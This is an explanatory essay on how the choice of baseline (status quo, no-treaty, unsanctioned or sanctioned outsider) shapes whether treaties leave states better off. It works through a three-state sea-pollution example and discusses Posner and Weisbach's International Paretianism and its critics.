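# Choosing baselines for judging whether international agreements leave parties better off, with and without sanctions

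## Better off compared with what?

A treaty leaves a state better off if the state's position under the treaty is better than its position in some other situation, which economists call the baseline. Some analysts compare the treaty with the world as it stands when talks open, some with the world that would follow if talks failed, and some with the position of a state that stays out while its neighbours sign. The same treaty can leave a state better off against one of these baselines and worse off against another.

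Domestic regulators face the same difficulty. In its guidelines for economic analyses, the US Environmental Protection Agency (2010) defines the baseline as a reference point that reflects "the world without the proposed regulation", and warns that how it is specified can profoundly influence the outcome. Agencies' practice falls short of this guidance. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, scored the baselines in US agencies' regulatory analyses from 0 to 5 and found an average of 2.4 for 2008 to 2010. Of 72 rules, four had an unclear or missing baseline, and 15 more had one that the agency asserted without supporting analysis or evidence.

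Treaties add complications because each party's future depends on what the other parties do, and because a state, unlike a firm under a domestic regulation, can decline to join. Both complications matter in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), which models a pause in frontier AI development by a leading country and a follower. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the model, cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. That gain depends on what each country expects to happen without the pause.

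### Five baselines

The **status quo baseline** is a party's position today, before the treaty. People can observe it, at least roughly, and politicians refer to it readily. But the party may not be able to keep that position. If a fish stock is collapsing or a rival is arming, the party will lose it whether or not anybody signs.

The **no-treaty baseline** is an uncertain forecast of how a party would fare if nobody concluded the treaty. Under US guidance on regulatory analysis, as the Mercatus Center summarises it, agencies should allow for changes in the market, changes in outside factors that affect costs and benefits, and forthcoming regulations. A treaty forecast needs the equivalents, including what states would do voluntarily. For example, Eyckmans and Tulkens (2005) show in *Optimal and Stable International Climate Agreements* that a self-interested country with no treaty still cuts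 its emissions somewhat, up to the point where its benefit from the last ton emitted equals the damage that ton does at home.

The **unsanctioned outsider baseline** is the party's expected position if the others sign, it stays out, and nobody penalises it. This can differ considerably from the no-treaty baseline because the members' actions also affect outsiders. Yu, van Ierland and colleagues (2017), in *Nash bargaining solutions for international climate agreements*, simulate climate treaties among twelve world regions over a century. In their model, Russia's position is worth about 837 billion dollars with no treaty, and about 885 billion if China and Brazil have one and Russia stays out.

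The **sanctioned outsider baseline** is the same, except that the members penalise the party for staying out. This penalty, called a participation sanction, lowers the value of staying outside. A compliance sanction instead penalises members for breaking rules they accepted, so it affects how they behave after joining.

The **entitlement baseline** is the position a party would be in if everyone, itself included, respected the others' rights. It depends on a view about what rights states have, so nobody can forecast it from trends.

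In bargaining theory, "status quo" often means what happens if the parties fail to agree, which is the no-treaty baseline. That is the same as the current situation only if nothing would change without a treaty.

The analyst must also choose whether "better off" means better by the government's own ranking of outcomes, which can include security, prestige and its hold on office, or higher welfare for the country's citizens. Posner and Weisbach (2013), in *International Paretianism*, take the state's own view when they argue that a feasible treaty must leave no party worse off. Eyckmans and Tulkens measure welfare by the discounted value of lifetime consumption, which is closer to citizens' welfare. The two measures can disagree, because a government may sign a treaty that leaves its citizens much worse off or refuse one that would benefit them. Either can be used, provided the analyst uses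 the same one throughout.

### Pareto improvements, compensation and free riding

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off than at a stated baseline. Eyckmans and Tulkens give two reasons for its appeal. The first is that avoiding waste means making any change that helps someone without hurting anyone else. The second is unanimity, since a party that would lose can veto the change. This second reason makes the test seem well suited to treaties, which bind only the states that consent. But the power a veto gives a party depends on whether the baseline is today's position or the future without a treaty.

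The compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in the 1930s, is weaker. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The winners don't have to pay this compensation, so a change that passes can leave some parties worse off.

Yu and colleagues use a climate model to compare a world in which twelve regions each act alone with one in which all twelve cut emissions to maximise their joint payoff. Cooperation raises the total payoff over a century from about 16,981 billion dollars to about 58,574 billion. Without payments between regions, however, China's payoff falls from 284 billion to minus 1,353 billion, and India's from 182 billion to 21 billion. Full cooperation therefore passes the compensation test easily but is not a Pareto improvement on the no-treaty baseline. Eyckmans and Tulkens report a similar pattern from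 a different model with six regions, in which China loses significantly and the group "rest of the world" loses slightly. They explain that China can cut emissions cheaply by replacing old coal plants, so an efficient treaty assigns it a large share of the cuts, while the model places a low value on the climate damage China avoids.

Eyckmans and Tulkens point out that an analyst who adds up national welfare with equal weights assumes either that money can move freely between countries or that everyone in the world values an extra euro equally. The second assumption is hard to defend because incomes differ so much.

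A side payment is money, technology or another benefit that a state receives in return for joining a treaty. The compensation test requires only that losers could be compensated. With the right side payments, they actually are, and a treaty that passes the test becomes a Pareto improvement on the same baseline.

Even then, states may stay away because of free riding, which means enjoying the benefits of others' restraint without sharing the cost. Eyckmans and Tulkens illustrate this with the United States and the European Union, each of which can ratify a climate treaty or not. They assume that the United States most prefers to stay out while the EU ratifies, followed by both ratifying, then neither, and lastly ratifying alone. The United States therefore does better by staying out whatever the EU does. If the EU reasons in the same way, nobody ratifies, although both would prefer joint ratification.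 The joint treaty is a Pareto improvement on the no-treaty baseline, but it fails the participation test for each party, which requires that a state do at least as well by joining as by staying out. The Kyoto Protocol nevertheless entered into force in 2005. The two economists attribute this to factors their simple example leaves out, namely the many countries taking part and their wide differences in emissions, wealth and exposure to climate change.

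### Three states and one treaty

An invented case brings these comparisons together. States A, B and C all pollute the sea they share, and they are negotiating a treaty that would require each to cut its discharges. The payoffs below are each state's expected change from today, in billions of dollars over the same period, so today's position counts as 0 for every state.

| Situation | A | B | C | Sum |
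|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No treaty | −8 | −20 | 10 | −18 |
| Treaty with all three | 6 | −5 | 4 | 5 |
| Outside while the other two sign | 3 | 2 | 12 | 17 |

Without a treaty the sea deteriorates. A suffers moderately, and B, which depends on its coast for its living, suffers badly. C expects to gain, because it has a growing chemical industry and a current that carries its waste away. The treaty stops most of the damage but costs every member money, and B's old factories make its share expensive. The last row gives each state's position if it alone stays out and is not penalised. These three figures cannot all hold at once, since each assumes that the other two states join. Their sum, 17, is the total the states could jointly claim in return for joining.

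Subtracting each baseline from the treaty payoff gives the verdicts.

| Baseline | A | B | C | Verdict on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | +6 | −5 | +4 | B loses |
| No treaty | +14 | +15 | −6 | C loses |
| Unsanctioned outsider | +3 | −7 | −8 | B and C stay out |
| Sanctioned outsider, penalty of 9 | +12 | +2 | +1 | All three join |

B's government can correctly tell its voters that the treaty will leave them 5 billion poorer than they are now, while its diplomats point out that the country would be 15 billion worse off without it. C ends up better off than today but worse off than it would be with no treaty. The treaty is not a Pareto improvement on either baseline, but it passes the compensation test on both. The winners gain 10 billion and the loser loses 5 billion compared with today; the figures are 29 billion and 6 billion compared with no treaty.

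C's verdict also shows how much the result can depend on a forecast. If C expected to gain 3 without the treaty, instead of the 10 in the table, the treaty's 4 would count as an improvement, and the no-treaty comparison would show no losers.

Measured against the unsanctioned outsider baseline, only A has reason to join. B would rather have 2 outside than −5 inside, and C would rather have 12 than 4. These figures assume that the other two states keep the treaty going when one leaves. Eyckmans and Tulkens describe a split among economists over this assumption. One school assumes that a departure dissolves the whole agreement, and cites an argument that far-sighted members would have an interest in leaving the weakened treaty too. Another assumes that the remaining members carry on with one state fewer. If a departure did end the treaty over the polluted sea, a state that left would be in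 its no-treaty position. The prospect of collapse would therefore give a state reason to join only if it would do worse with no treaty than inside one. B would join, because it would get −20 with no treaty, but C would still refuse, because it would get 10.

Now suppose that the members penalise any outsider, which lowers the outsider's position by 9 and doesn't affect their own. The outside positions drop to −6 for A, −7 for B and 3 for C, and each state does better by joining. B would be indifferent at a penalty of 7 and C at a penalty of 8, so 9 is the smallest whole-number penalty that leaves every state better off signing. Whether real penalties are large enough, and whether states believe they will be imposed, are empirical questions.

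Once all three have joined, nobody pays the penalty, but the treaty still gives them 6, −5 and 4. B is still 5 below today, and C is 6 below its no-treaty future. Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, argues that outcomes like C's can arise even where cooperation is strictly voluntary, because some actors can go ahead without the others. States may then rationally join an arrangement even though they expect absolute losses compared with the non-cooperative outcome.

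### What side payments add

If B and C are the reluctant states, A might try to pay them. The treaty is worth 5 in total, and side payments only redistribute that sum. Without penalties, the three states need at least 3, 2 and 12 to join willingly, which makes 17. The treaty falls 12 short of that, so no scheme of payments can keep all three in the treaty.

Imposing the same penalty of 4 on any outsider lowers each of the three claims by 4, which closes the gap of 12. Without side payments, the members needed a penalty of 9. The table shows what becomes possible at a penalty of 4 and at two higher levels.

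| Penalty | Outside positions (A, B, C) | A possible division of the 5 | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1, −2, 8 | −1, −2, 8 | Nobody does better by leaving |
| 5 | −2, −3, 7 | −2, −3, 10 | Also, nobody is below the no-treaty baseline |
| 7 | −4, −5, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | Also, nobody is below today |

At a penalty of 4, only one division is workable, and it leaves all three states indifferent between joining and leaving. A's treaty payoff is 6, but it gives up 7, with 3 going to B and 4 to C. A and B end up slightly worse off than they are today, and C ends up 2 below what it would get in the future without a treaty.

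A penalty of 5 leaves some slack, all of which can go to C. A pays 8, B receives 2 and C receives 6. C then has 10, the same as it would have without a treaty, while A and B have −2 and −3, far above the −8 and −20 they would have without one. With these payments, the treaty is a Pareto improvement on the no-treaty baseline, although two of its three members are worse off than they are today.

With a penalty of 7, a division is possible that leaves no party worse off than it is today. A pays 6, of which 5 goes to B and 1 goes to C. A and B end up where they are now, and C gains 5. But C would have gained 10 without a treaty, so it gets only half the gain it expected.

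No division of what the treaty produces can satisfy both standards. To leave nobody below today's level or the no-treaty baseline, A and B each need at least 0 and C needs at least 10. That requires a total of 10, but the treaty produces only 5. A heavier penalty does not help, because penalties on outsiders do not increase what the members can share. The negotiators must choose which baseline to protect, and that choice decides whether C or its two neighbours bear the loss.

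These results hold generally. For each state *i*, let *tᵢ* be its payoff under the treaty before side payments, *bᵢ* its position at the chosen baseline, *oᵢ* its position as an unsanctioned outsider, and *pᵢ* the penalty for staying out. Σ means the sum over all states.

- Without side payments, the treaty is a Pareto improvement if *tᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* for every state, with *tᵢ* > *bᵢ* for at least one.
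- Without side payments, every state passes the participation test if *tᵢ* ≥ *oᵢ* − *pᵢ* for every state.
- Side payments can bring every state up to its baseline if Σ*tᵢ* ≥ Σ*bᵢ*. If the left side is strictly larger, the treaty passes the compensation test and payments can turn it into a Pareto improvement.
- Side payments can hold every state in the treaty if Σ*tᵢ* ≥ Σ(*oᵢ* − *pᵢ*). With the same penalty *p* for each of *n* states, this means *p* ≥ (Σ*oᵢ* − Σ*tᵢ*)/*n*. In the example that is 12/3, or 4.
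- Side payments can do both at once if Σ*tᵢ* ≥ Σmax(*bᵢ*, *oᵢ* − *pᵢ*), where "max" picks the larger of the two figures for each state.
- To protect two baselines together, *bᵢ* in these conditions becomes the higher of the state's two baseline positions.

The conditions assume that payments lose no value when transferred and that states consider leaving one at a time. Yu and colleagues state that, without penalties, a treaty can be stable only if its total payoff is at least the sum of what each member would get outside it.

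How restrictive this is for real problems depends on the model. With payments designed to give each member at least what it would get outside the coalition, Yu and colleagues find more than 190 stable climate coalitions, but none with more than six of the twelve regions. The best of them joins Europe, China, India and the rest of the world, and closes 36 per cent of the welfare gap between no cooperation and full cooperation. In Eyckmans and Tulkens's six-region model, a stable coalition of the United States, the European Union, China and the rest of the world closes 94.5 per cent of the gap. Neither figure is a forecast of what diplomats could achieve, and some of the difference between them may come from the number of regions, because a model that groups many countries into one region leaves out their temptation to free ride on one another.

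Whether payments keep members in a treaty depends on the baseline they guarantee as well as on their size. Eyckmans and Tulkens apply two payment schemes to a simplified Kyoto coalition of Japan, the European Union and the former Soviet Union. Without payments, the former Soviet Union does better outside the coalition. The scheme of Chander and Tulkens guarantees every member its no-treaty position plus a share of the joint gain. This keeps the former Soviet Union in, but Japan pays so much that it would do better as a free rider. The scheme of Eyckmans and Finus first guarantees every member its free-rider position, then divides what is left. All three members stay, because their treaty creates enough value to cover all three free-rider positions.

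### How the baseline shapes fair shares

Suppose that the three states around the sea have settled who will participate and want to divide the 5 fairly. Under a rule of "equal gains for all", each state's share depends on the baseline. If they measure gains from today, each state receives 5/3, or about 1.7. If they measure from the no-treaty baseline, the treaty creates a joint gain of 23, from −18 to 5, and each state should gain 23/3, or about 7.7. A then ends at about −0.3, B at −12.3 and C at 17.7. In general, each state receives *bᵢ* + (Σ*tᵢ* − Σ*bᵢ*)/*n*.

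Under the same rule, B's result differs by 14 billion depending on the baseline. B fears the world without a treaty more than the others do, and this puts B at a disadvantage under the no-treaty baseline, because almost any deal counts as a large gain for it. C benefits from this baseline because its prospects without a treaty are good. A negotiator who expects the others to use this baseline therefore has a motive to overstate how well their country would do without a treaty.

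The standard model of bargaining also predicts the equal split over the no-treaty baseline when money can move freely and the parties have equal bargaining power. In this model, the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over a fixed disagreement point, the set of payoffs they receive if they fail to agree. Climate economists usually place this point at the no-treaty baseline. Harstad (2023), in *International Climate Action*, notes that models of negotiations like those at Kyoto often use the Nash solution, with each country's utility measured against "business as usual". He considers the approximation no longer justifiable for the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own contribution.

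Unequal bargaining power changes how the parties split the gains from an agreement, but it doesn't change the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without one. Yu and colleagues try five sources of power. In a treaty among all twelve regions, the United States pays about 6,364 billion dollars over the century if patience determines power, and about 1,313 billion if national income does.

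Outside options and disagreement points are easy to confuse, but they affect bargaining differently. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish three ways in which talks can fail. A party may leave for its best alternative (its outside option), an outside event may end the talks, or the talks may continue forever without agreement. In their two-party model, the disagreement point reflects what the parties receive during deadlock and after an outside event ends the talks. An outside option affects the result only if it is worth more to a party than the share that party would otherwise get. If this is true of one party, that party receives the value of its outside option and the other gets the rest. If it is true of both, they make no deal.

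In the polluted sea example, if the no-treaty baseline is the disagreement point and outsiders face a penalty of 9, equal gains would leave B with −12.3. But B can get −7 by staying out and bearing the penalty, so A and C must raise B to this floor of −7. That leaves a total of 12 for A and C. Each gains 5 over its no-treaty position, which puts A at −3 and C at 15.

This extends a two-party rule to three states, where the theory is less secure. Binmore and colleagues report an example by the economist Avner Shaked in which three players take turns proposing a division and, if they are patient enough, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues also caution that their theory has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be. For two parties, experimental evidence supports treating an outside option as a floor. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked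 and Sutton (1989) criticise the habit of using outside options as the disagreement point. They report that their rival prediction, that such options are irrelevant unless a bargainer would actually take them up, performed well against the conventional one.

Threats can also move the reference point. In a later model, Nash let each party first commit to what it would do if talks failed, and those commitments fixed the disagreement point. *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) lets the final division depend on both the status quo and the threat point, and obtains a class of solutions instead of Nash's single solution.

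If the reference point is each party's position as a penalised outsider, the distribution of penalties affects the treaty's terms as well as its membership. With an equal penalty of 9 on any outsider, giving each party the same gain over its outside position leaves A with −1, B with −2 and C with 8. Any other equal penalty gives the same division, because it lowers all three starting points by the same amount. A and B do better if they can penalise C more heavily. Raising the penalty on C alone from 9 to 12 changes the division to 0, −1 and 6, so C gives up 2 billion to avoid a penalty that nobody imposes.

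## Must a treaty make every party better off?

International law generally binds a state to a treaty only if the state agrees to it. From this starting point Posner and Weisbach, two law professors at the University of Chicago, draw a conclusion about which treaties are possible. Under their principle of International Paretianism, a feasible treaty must benefit at least one state and leave no party worse off by its own lights. They think that nearly every major proposal for a climate treaty fails this test. Their argument has four steps:

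1. A treaty needs the consent of every state that it would bind.
2. Governments consent only to what advances their state's interests as they perceive them, and they may perceive them wrongly.
3. These interests can include moral aims, but history suggests that states care mainly about wealth and security.
4. A state that expects to lose from a treaty will therefore refuse to join, and a treaty that depends on that state will fail.

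Climate change is the original case because the countries whose cuts matter most may not be the ones that gain most from them. In an earlier article, the legal scholars Posner and Sunstein suppose that the best carbon tax for the world is 70 dollars a ton. The United States has high emissions and comparatively little to fear from warming, so it might do better with a worldwide tax of 30, 20 or 10 dollars, and the 70-dollar tax might leave it worse off. If it will not sign at a loss, the countries that would gain must either accept a lower tax or pay the United States to join.

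### A limit on what is feasible

Posner and Weisbach use International Paretianism to keep recommendations within the range of what governments would accept. They do not claim that making a state worse off is wrong. International Paretianism is "not even a weak ethical principle", because the Pareto principle is an ethical standard in economics only when applied to people, not states. A treaty can serve a state's interests, as its government sees them, and still do great harm to many of its citizens.

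Posner and Weisbach compare the requirement that a treaty make every party better off to a participation constraint, a condition that a policy must meet if people are to go along with it. If a government never audited anyone, people would hide their income. Economists therefore look for the best tax among those that people will pay, and Posner and Weisbach want diplomats to look for the best treaty among those that states will sign. They suspect that their opponents already accept limits of this kind. Advocates of giving everyone an equal right to emit do not propose sharing out each country's natural resources in the same way, presumably because no country would agree.

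The philosopher Simon Caney accepts that a treaty must be feasible, but argues that voters have a duty not to punish a government for signing a fair but burdensome one. Posner answers in *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice* that voters do not recognise this duty, so the treaty remains infeasible. They disagree about how far to take voters' attitudes as given. Posner's approach is more useful to a negotiator who needs signatures soon, while Caney's allows more for the possibility of persuading voters to accept a different treaty later.

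Lefkowitz (2023), in *Political Feasibility and a Global Climate Treaty*, quotes Weisbach as later calling the principle's name, "Paretianism", a mistake, because what a nation would do does not clearly correspond to what makes its people better off. Lefkowitz nevertheless defends the principle itself as a matter of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of effective means to one's ends, in a world where people will sacrifice very little for foreigners. Weisbach also points out that *Climate Change Justice*, the 2010 book he co-wrote, says that wealthy people in rich nations have an obligation to help the poor, so he and his co-author did not mean to exclude ethics from climate policy.

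### Evidence from existing treaties

Posner and Weisbach base their principle on the historical record. Most treaties deal with routine matters such as extradition, taxation and embassies. Governments negotiate them to get particular benefits for their citizens, and can renegotiate the ones that turn out badly. The closest parallel to a climate treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States approached Europe about a treaty after concluding that cuts would serve its interests even if it acted alone. But the protocol also restricted trade with states that stayed out, so other governments may have joined to avoid those restrictions.

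Posner and Weisbach argue that human rights treaties also satisfy the principle, even though they restrict how a government treats its own citizens and offer it little in exchange. The treaties rarely conflicted with the practices of liberal democracies, and where they did, those states entered reservations that excused them. Authoritarian states joined "in return for bribes or in response to threats" and mostly ignored what they had signed. Countries moving towards democracy did change their behaviour, but their governments had joined because they wanted to lock in liberal rights.

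International institutions also give states ways to avoid losses. The World Trade Organization makes policy by consensus, states can exempt themselves from some powers of the International Court of Justice, and the World Health Organization cannot issue binding orders. States don't have to use the International Monetary Fund. Almost all such bodies let members leave, and none has enforcement power of its own. Posner and Weisbach conclude that nearly all decisions by these institutions "roughly satisfy" the principle. They place the burden of proof on anyone who expects states to behave differently over the climate.

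Later climate diplomacy is consistent with this. Genovese, in *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, describes a shift in 2015 to the more flexible Paris Agreement, under which no country has to accept a target it did not choose.

The record is good evidence that states seldom give others the power to impose losses on them. It is weaker evidence that every party gained, because Posner and Weisbach mostly infer those gains from states' decisions to join and their freedom to leave.

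### Which baseline does the principle need?

Posner and Weisbach's definition uses the "status quo" as the baseline for judging a treaty. If this means each state's position today, the principle has odd results for climate treaties. Budolfson (2021) notes in *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change* that mainstream economic models assume people in the future will be significantly richer than people now. A treaty could therefore slow a country's growth a good deal and still leave it richer in 2060 than it is today. Such a treaty would satisfy the principle, although the government would regard it as a heavy loss. Where conditions are getting worse, the same reading is too strict. In the polluted-sea example, it would rule out a treaty that spares State B most of a disaster, because B would still be worse off than it is today.

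Posner and Weisbach's case for a climate treaty needs the no-treaty baseline. They expect emissions cuts to create a surplus that states can share, because humanity will be worse off in the future without the cuts. That surplus exists only in comparison with the worse future. In the reply to Caney, Posner says explicitly that the treaty must make every state better off "relative to the world in which no treaty exists". Another critic, Paul Baer, objected that the principle treats the status quo as legitimate. Posner and Weisbach replied that it merely assumes the status quo will continue unless states agree to change it. Since the climate will keep changing without a treaty, "status quo" here has to mean the course the world is already on. The same comparison applies to peace treaties. Guzman (2012) writes in *Against Consent* that each party to the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty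 Years' War in 1648, had to believe it was better off than with continued war.

The human rights example requires a different baseline. Suppose a government would prefer a human rights treaty not to exist, but signs because a donor threatens to cut off its aid. It is worse off than it would be without the treaty or the threat, though perhaps not by much if it ignores its promises. It is better off only compared with refusing to sign and losing the aid, which is the sanctioned outsider baseline. Similarly, in the tax example, audits and fines make paying better than cheating, but many taxpayers would still prefer no tax at all.

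| Part of the argument | Baseline it needs | What the principle then rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The definition, read literally | Status quo | Treaties that leave a party worse off than today |
| The surplus from cutting emissions | No treaty | Treaties that leave a party worse off than it would be if nobody signed |
| The participation constraint, without penalties | Unsanctioned outsider | Treaties that a party would rather leave to the others |
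| Human rights treaties joined under threat | Sanctioned outsider | Treaties that are worse for a party than staying out and bearing the penalty |

The difference matters for the treaties that Posner and Weisbach most want to exclude. They doubt that the United States would sign a treaty that gave it 50 billion dollars in climate benefits at a cost of 150 billion. Such a treaty would leave it 100 billion worse off than no treaty. But suppose the other countries would go ahead without it, and their cuts alone would be worth 30 billion to it. It would then do 130 billion better by staying out. If the others imposed a penalty of 140 billion on it for staying out, it would do better by joining, so the treaty would pass the participation test even though the United States would still be 100 billion worse off than with no treaty.

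Budolfson bases his main objection on this possibility. As he reconstructs the realist argument, nations act only in the interests of their current citizens, and the best climate policy would make the current citizens of many rich nations worse off unless somebody compensated them. The best feasible treaty must therefore compensate them. Budolfson replies that this does not follow, because other nations can use threats and sanctions to change what is in a nation's interest. He concedes that simple threats of tariffs may not be credible, since the target can retaliate and make them too expensive to carry out. How much the principle rules out therefore depends on which penalties states would actually impose. In Gruber's theory, the other states can change a country's options without penalties, by going ahead without it.

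Free riding can also defeat a treaty that leaves every party better off than it would be without one. This is consistent with Posner and Weisbach's principle, which they present as a requirement for a viable treaty without claiming that meeting it guarantees success.

Posner and Weisbach also leave unclear whether harm to outsiders counts. In one place they require that no "state party" be worse off, and in another that the treaty harm "no other states". Guzman gives the example of the oil cartel OPEC, whose members have all agreed to its practices and benefit from them, while most other states suffer. OPEC satisfies the principle only if harm to outsiders is ignored. Counting that harm would also rule out treaties that rely on participation sanctions whenever members actually have to impose them.

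### Is the principle empty?

If a state's interests can include anything it cares about, every treaty that states sign may satisfy the principle automatically. Baer made this objection, and Jamieson (2013) develops it into a dilemma in *Climate Change, Consequentialism, and the Road Ahead*. In the 2010 book, states must believe that a treaty makes them better off "by their lights". But a state might want a large military, the spread of democracy or the welfare of all humanity. On this weak reading, Jamieson writes, the principle amounts to little more than the claim that states sign treaties whose results they want.

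On a stronger reading, states must gain economically. Jamieson considers this false, because nations fight wars against drugs and terrorism, or for human rights in remote places, at great economic cost. His domestic example is California, which spent 4 billion dollars over 34 years to execute thirteen prisoners. Attributing a hidden economic benefit to every such policy would make the theory impossible to refute.

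Posner and Weisbach respond that their view of states' interests is an empirical assumption, which evidence could overturn. They do not expect Americans to accept most of the cost of climate policy out of moral duty because, they say, no country has ever defined its interests so broadly. Jamieson thinks the principle then adds little to these empirical beliefs, and that Posner and Weisbach offer little support for them. To predict what states will accept, he would look at particular attitudes, such as the strength of green ideas in Europe or the suspicion of treaties in the United States.

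The reply keeps the principle from being empty but leaves it imprecise. If a rich country ratified a very costly treaty for moral reasons and under no pressure, that would count against the principle. Posner and Weisbach acknowledge that states sometimes act morally, as when Western nations rejected the international slave trade in the nineteenth century, but they do not say how large a moral sacrifice would prove them wrong. Their most defensible claim is a prediction that states will refuse large uncompensated losses.

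### Fairness and the division of the surplus

The no-treaty baseline favours countries with little to fear from climate change, just as it favoured state C. Budolfson says that poor, vulnerable nations such as Tuvalu would make large transfers to rich ones such as the United States, and calls this "massively unjust". Farber, in *Climate Justice*, agrees with Posner and Weisbach that overly aggressive ethical claims could derail an agreement, but argues that the two give justice too marginal a role and that developed countries have a special responsibility for climate change.

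Posner (2013), in *You Can Have Either Climate Justice or a Climate Treaty. Not both*, replies that the fairer treaty is not available, because insisting on reparations from countries like the United States to countries like Bangladesh would doom the negotiations. He and Weisbach also doubt that a climate treaty is a good way to help the poor. If rich countries will give away only a fixed share of their income, any help they give through the treaty will reduce their other aid. An inexpensive treaty would then help poor countries by limiting climate change and leave the aid budget free for other uses. This argument fails if payments under a treaty would come on top of existing aid. Sunstein, Posner's former co-author, takes a more generous view of what rich countries owe. In *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice*, he argues that a nation should take into account the harm it does to other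 nations, and he supports a degree of redistribution from wealthy nations to poor ones.

Unfair terms may also make a treaty less feasible, because poor countries can refuse to sign. Posner and Weisbach consider a case in which the Indian public insists on large transfers as a matter of justice. The other countries can give India a larger share and still gain if it demands less than the whole surplus, but no treaty is possible if it demands more. Lefkowitz describes a deadlock that could arise if rich states prefer no treaty to any sacrifice, and poor states prefer no treaty to one that asks no sacrifice of the rich. He thinks poor states would probably sign anyway, and points out that several Central American countries joined a trade agreement with the United States that ignored or worsened its unjust treatment of them. A regional trade agreement is weak evidence about a global climate treaty,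 but it suggests that states may sign despite resentment.

Another objection is that self-interested states will each demand as much of the surplus as they can get, so bargaining power will determine every country's share and leave no role for ethics. Posner and Weisbach call this objection coherent but say they do not know whether it is correct. They suggest that voters may punish a leader who accepts a loss but forgive one who accepts a smaller gain, which would leave well-meaning leaders some freedom to be fair. They add that even if the objection is right, an unfair treaty would be better than continued warming.

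This response depends on voters recognising that they have gained. Gains over the no-treaty baseline are hard to see because they are largely avoided damage. Voters who compare life under the treaty with life today may notice only higher energy bills, and punish a leader for a treaty that benefits them.

Budolfson doubts that payments between countries can make everyone alive today better off. He cites a multi-region model by the economist William Nordhaus, in which the best climate policy with a single global carbon tax leaves every region with lower output than no policy until nearly 2100. If every region loses until then, moving money between regions cannot make them all better off. Transfers from richer future generations, for instance through public borrowing, might solve this problem. But a rich country could then compensate its current citizens at the expense of its own future ones,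 and would not need money from poor countries. Russia and Canada are possible exceptions, because they may suffer little from warming even in the long run.

Budolfson's calculation disproves the claim that the principle offers gains for all only if states care solely about their current citizens' economic output. Posner and Weisbach let each state define its own interests, so a government that cares about its citizens' grandchildren could count the later benefits as a gain. Steele (2021), in *Pareto improvements and Feasible Climate Solutions*, also questions the principle's assumptions about what is feasible and which Pareto improvements are available.

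### What a consent rule prevents

Guzman agrees that states rarely accept a treaty that would leave them worse off, but he regards this as a defect of international law. Suppose one country's factories pollute its neighbour, and stricter rules would help the neighbour more than they would hurt the polluter. A consent rule lets the polluter refuse, so it blocks many changes that pass the compensation test. Guzman calls this a status quo bias. The rule protects a state's existing legal rights, such as the right to fish on the high seas, which remains in force even as the fish disappear.

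Guzman examines three reasons for requiring consent and finds none of them decisive:

- **Compliance:** States may be more likely to obey rules they have accepted. But they often break those too, and a rule can be useful even if many states violate it, as the ban on war crimes is if it prevents some of them.
- **Legitimacy:** Rules made without consent may seem illegitimate. But most people would consider it undemocratic to require unanimity for domestic laws, because small groups could then block anything.
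- **Welfare:** Consent keeps out rules that do more harm than good. But it also keeps out many rules that would do more good than harm.

Side payments could in theory win over the states that refuse, but the bargaining is often too difficult, especially when many states take part. Twenty-three states negotiated the original General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) after the Second World War, while its successor, the WTO, began in 1995 with 128 members.

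Parties can find acceptable compensation by negotiating several issues together. In *Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations*, Thiessen, Bunzl and Beaumont (2026) use software to combine issues into packages that benefit every party, judged by its own private preferences. They tested this in a simulation, which shows how such packages could be built but not whether governments would accept them.

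### Ways around the consent rule

States can also obtain consent by taking away the alternative. Iceland, worried that British boats were exhausting its fish stocks, claimed exclusive fishing rights out to 12 miles soon after a 1958 United Nations conference. It extended the claim to 50 miles in 1972. The International Court of Justice then ruled for Britain, but Iceland still extended the claim to 200 miles in 1975. Other countries made similar claims, and by 1982 fifty-five had declared 200-mile exclusive economic zones. Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union opposed such extensions, but could no longer preserve the old freedom to fish by withholding their consent. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea accepted the 200-mile zones. Guzman argues that states consented to it only because the earlier situation was no longer available.

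He gives a similar account of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Developing countries had long resisted strong patent and copyright rules. On one interpretation, they accepted them in exchange for better access to rich countries' markets. On the other, they had no real choice, because joining the WTO required accepting TRIPS and staying out meant losing the benefits of the old GATT system. In that case, they may have been worse off than if the old system had continued, but better off than outside the new one. This comparison does not settle whether such pressure amounts to extortion.

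An all-or-nothing treaty removes the alternative more openly, by binding nobody unless everybody joins. But a state that prefers no agreement at all, like state C, can still refuse, and its refusal keeps the treaty from binding anyone. Guzman suggests that some of the states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may have had this preference.

Majority voting lets a group act over a member's objection, so a government may have to accept a decision that leaves it worse off. In 2009 the Treaty of Lisbon extended majority voting in the European Union's Council of Ministers and made the required majority easier to reach. Supporters argued that adding ten members had made unanimity too demanding. Losing a vote is compatible with Posner and Weisbach's principle if the government expects to gain from membership as a whole. They make this argument about WTO trade disputes, where one side must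 lose each case but every member may have expected to benefit from the system when it joined. The principle then applies to the decision to join an institution rather than to each of its rulings.

The United Nations Security Council goes further. It can legally bind states against their will, except for its five permanent members, which have vetoes. Posner and Weisbach treat the United Nations as a near-exception to their account, but play it down because the organisation cannot enforce its decisions. Guzman adds that the Council can authorise states to use force but cannot order them to, and that it rarely gives such authorisation. Its power over an unwilling state therefore depends on whether other states are willing to act.

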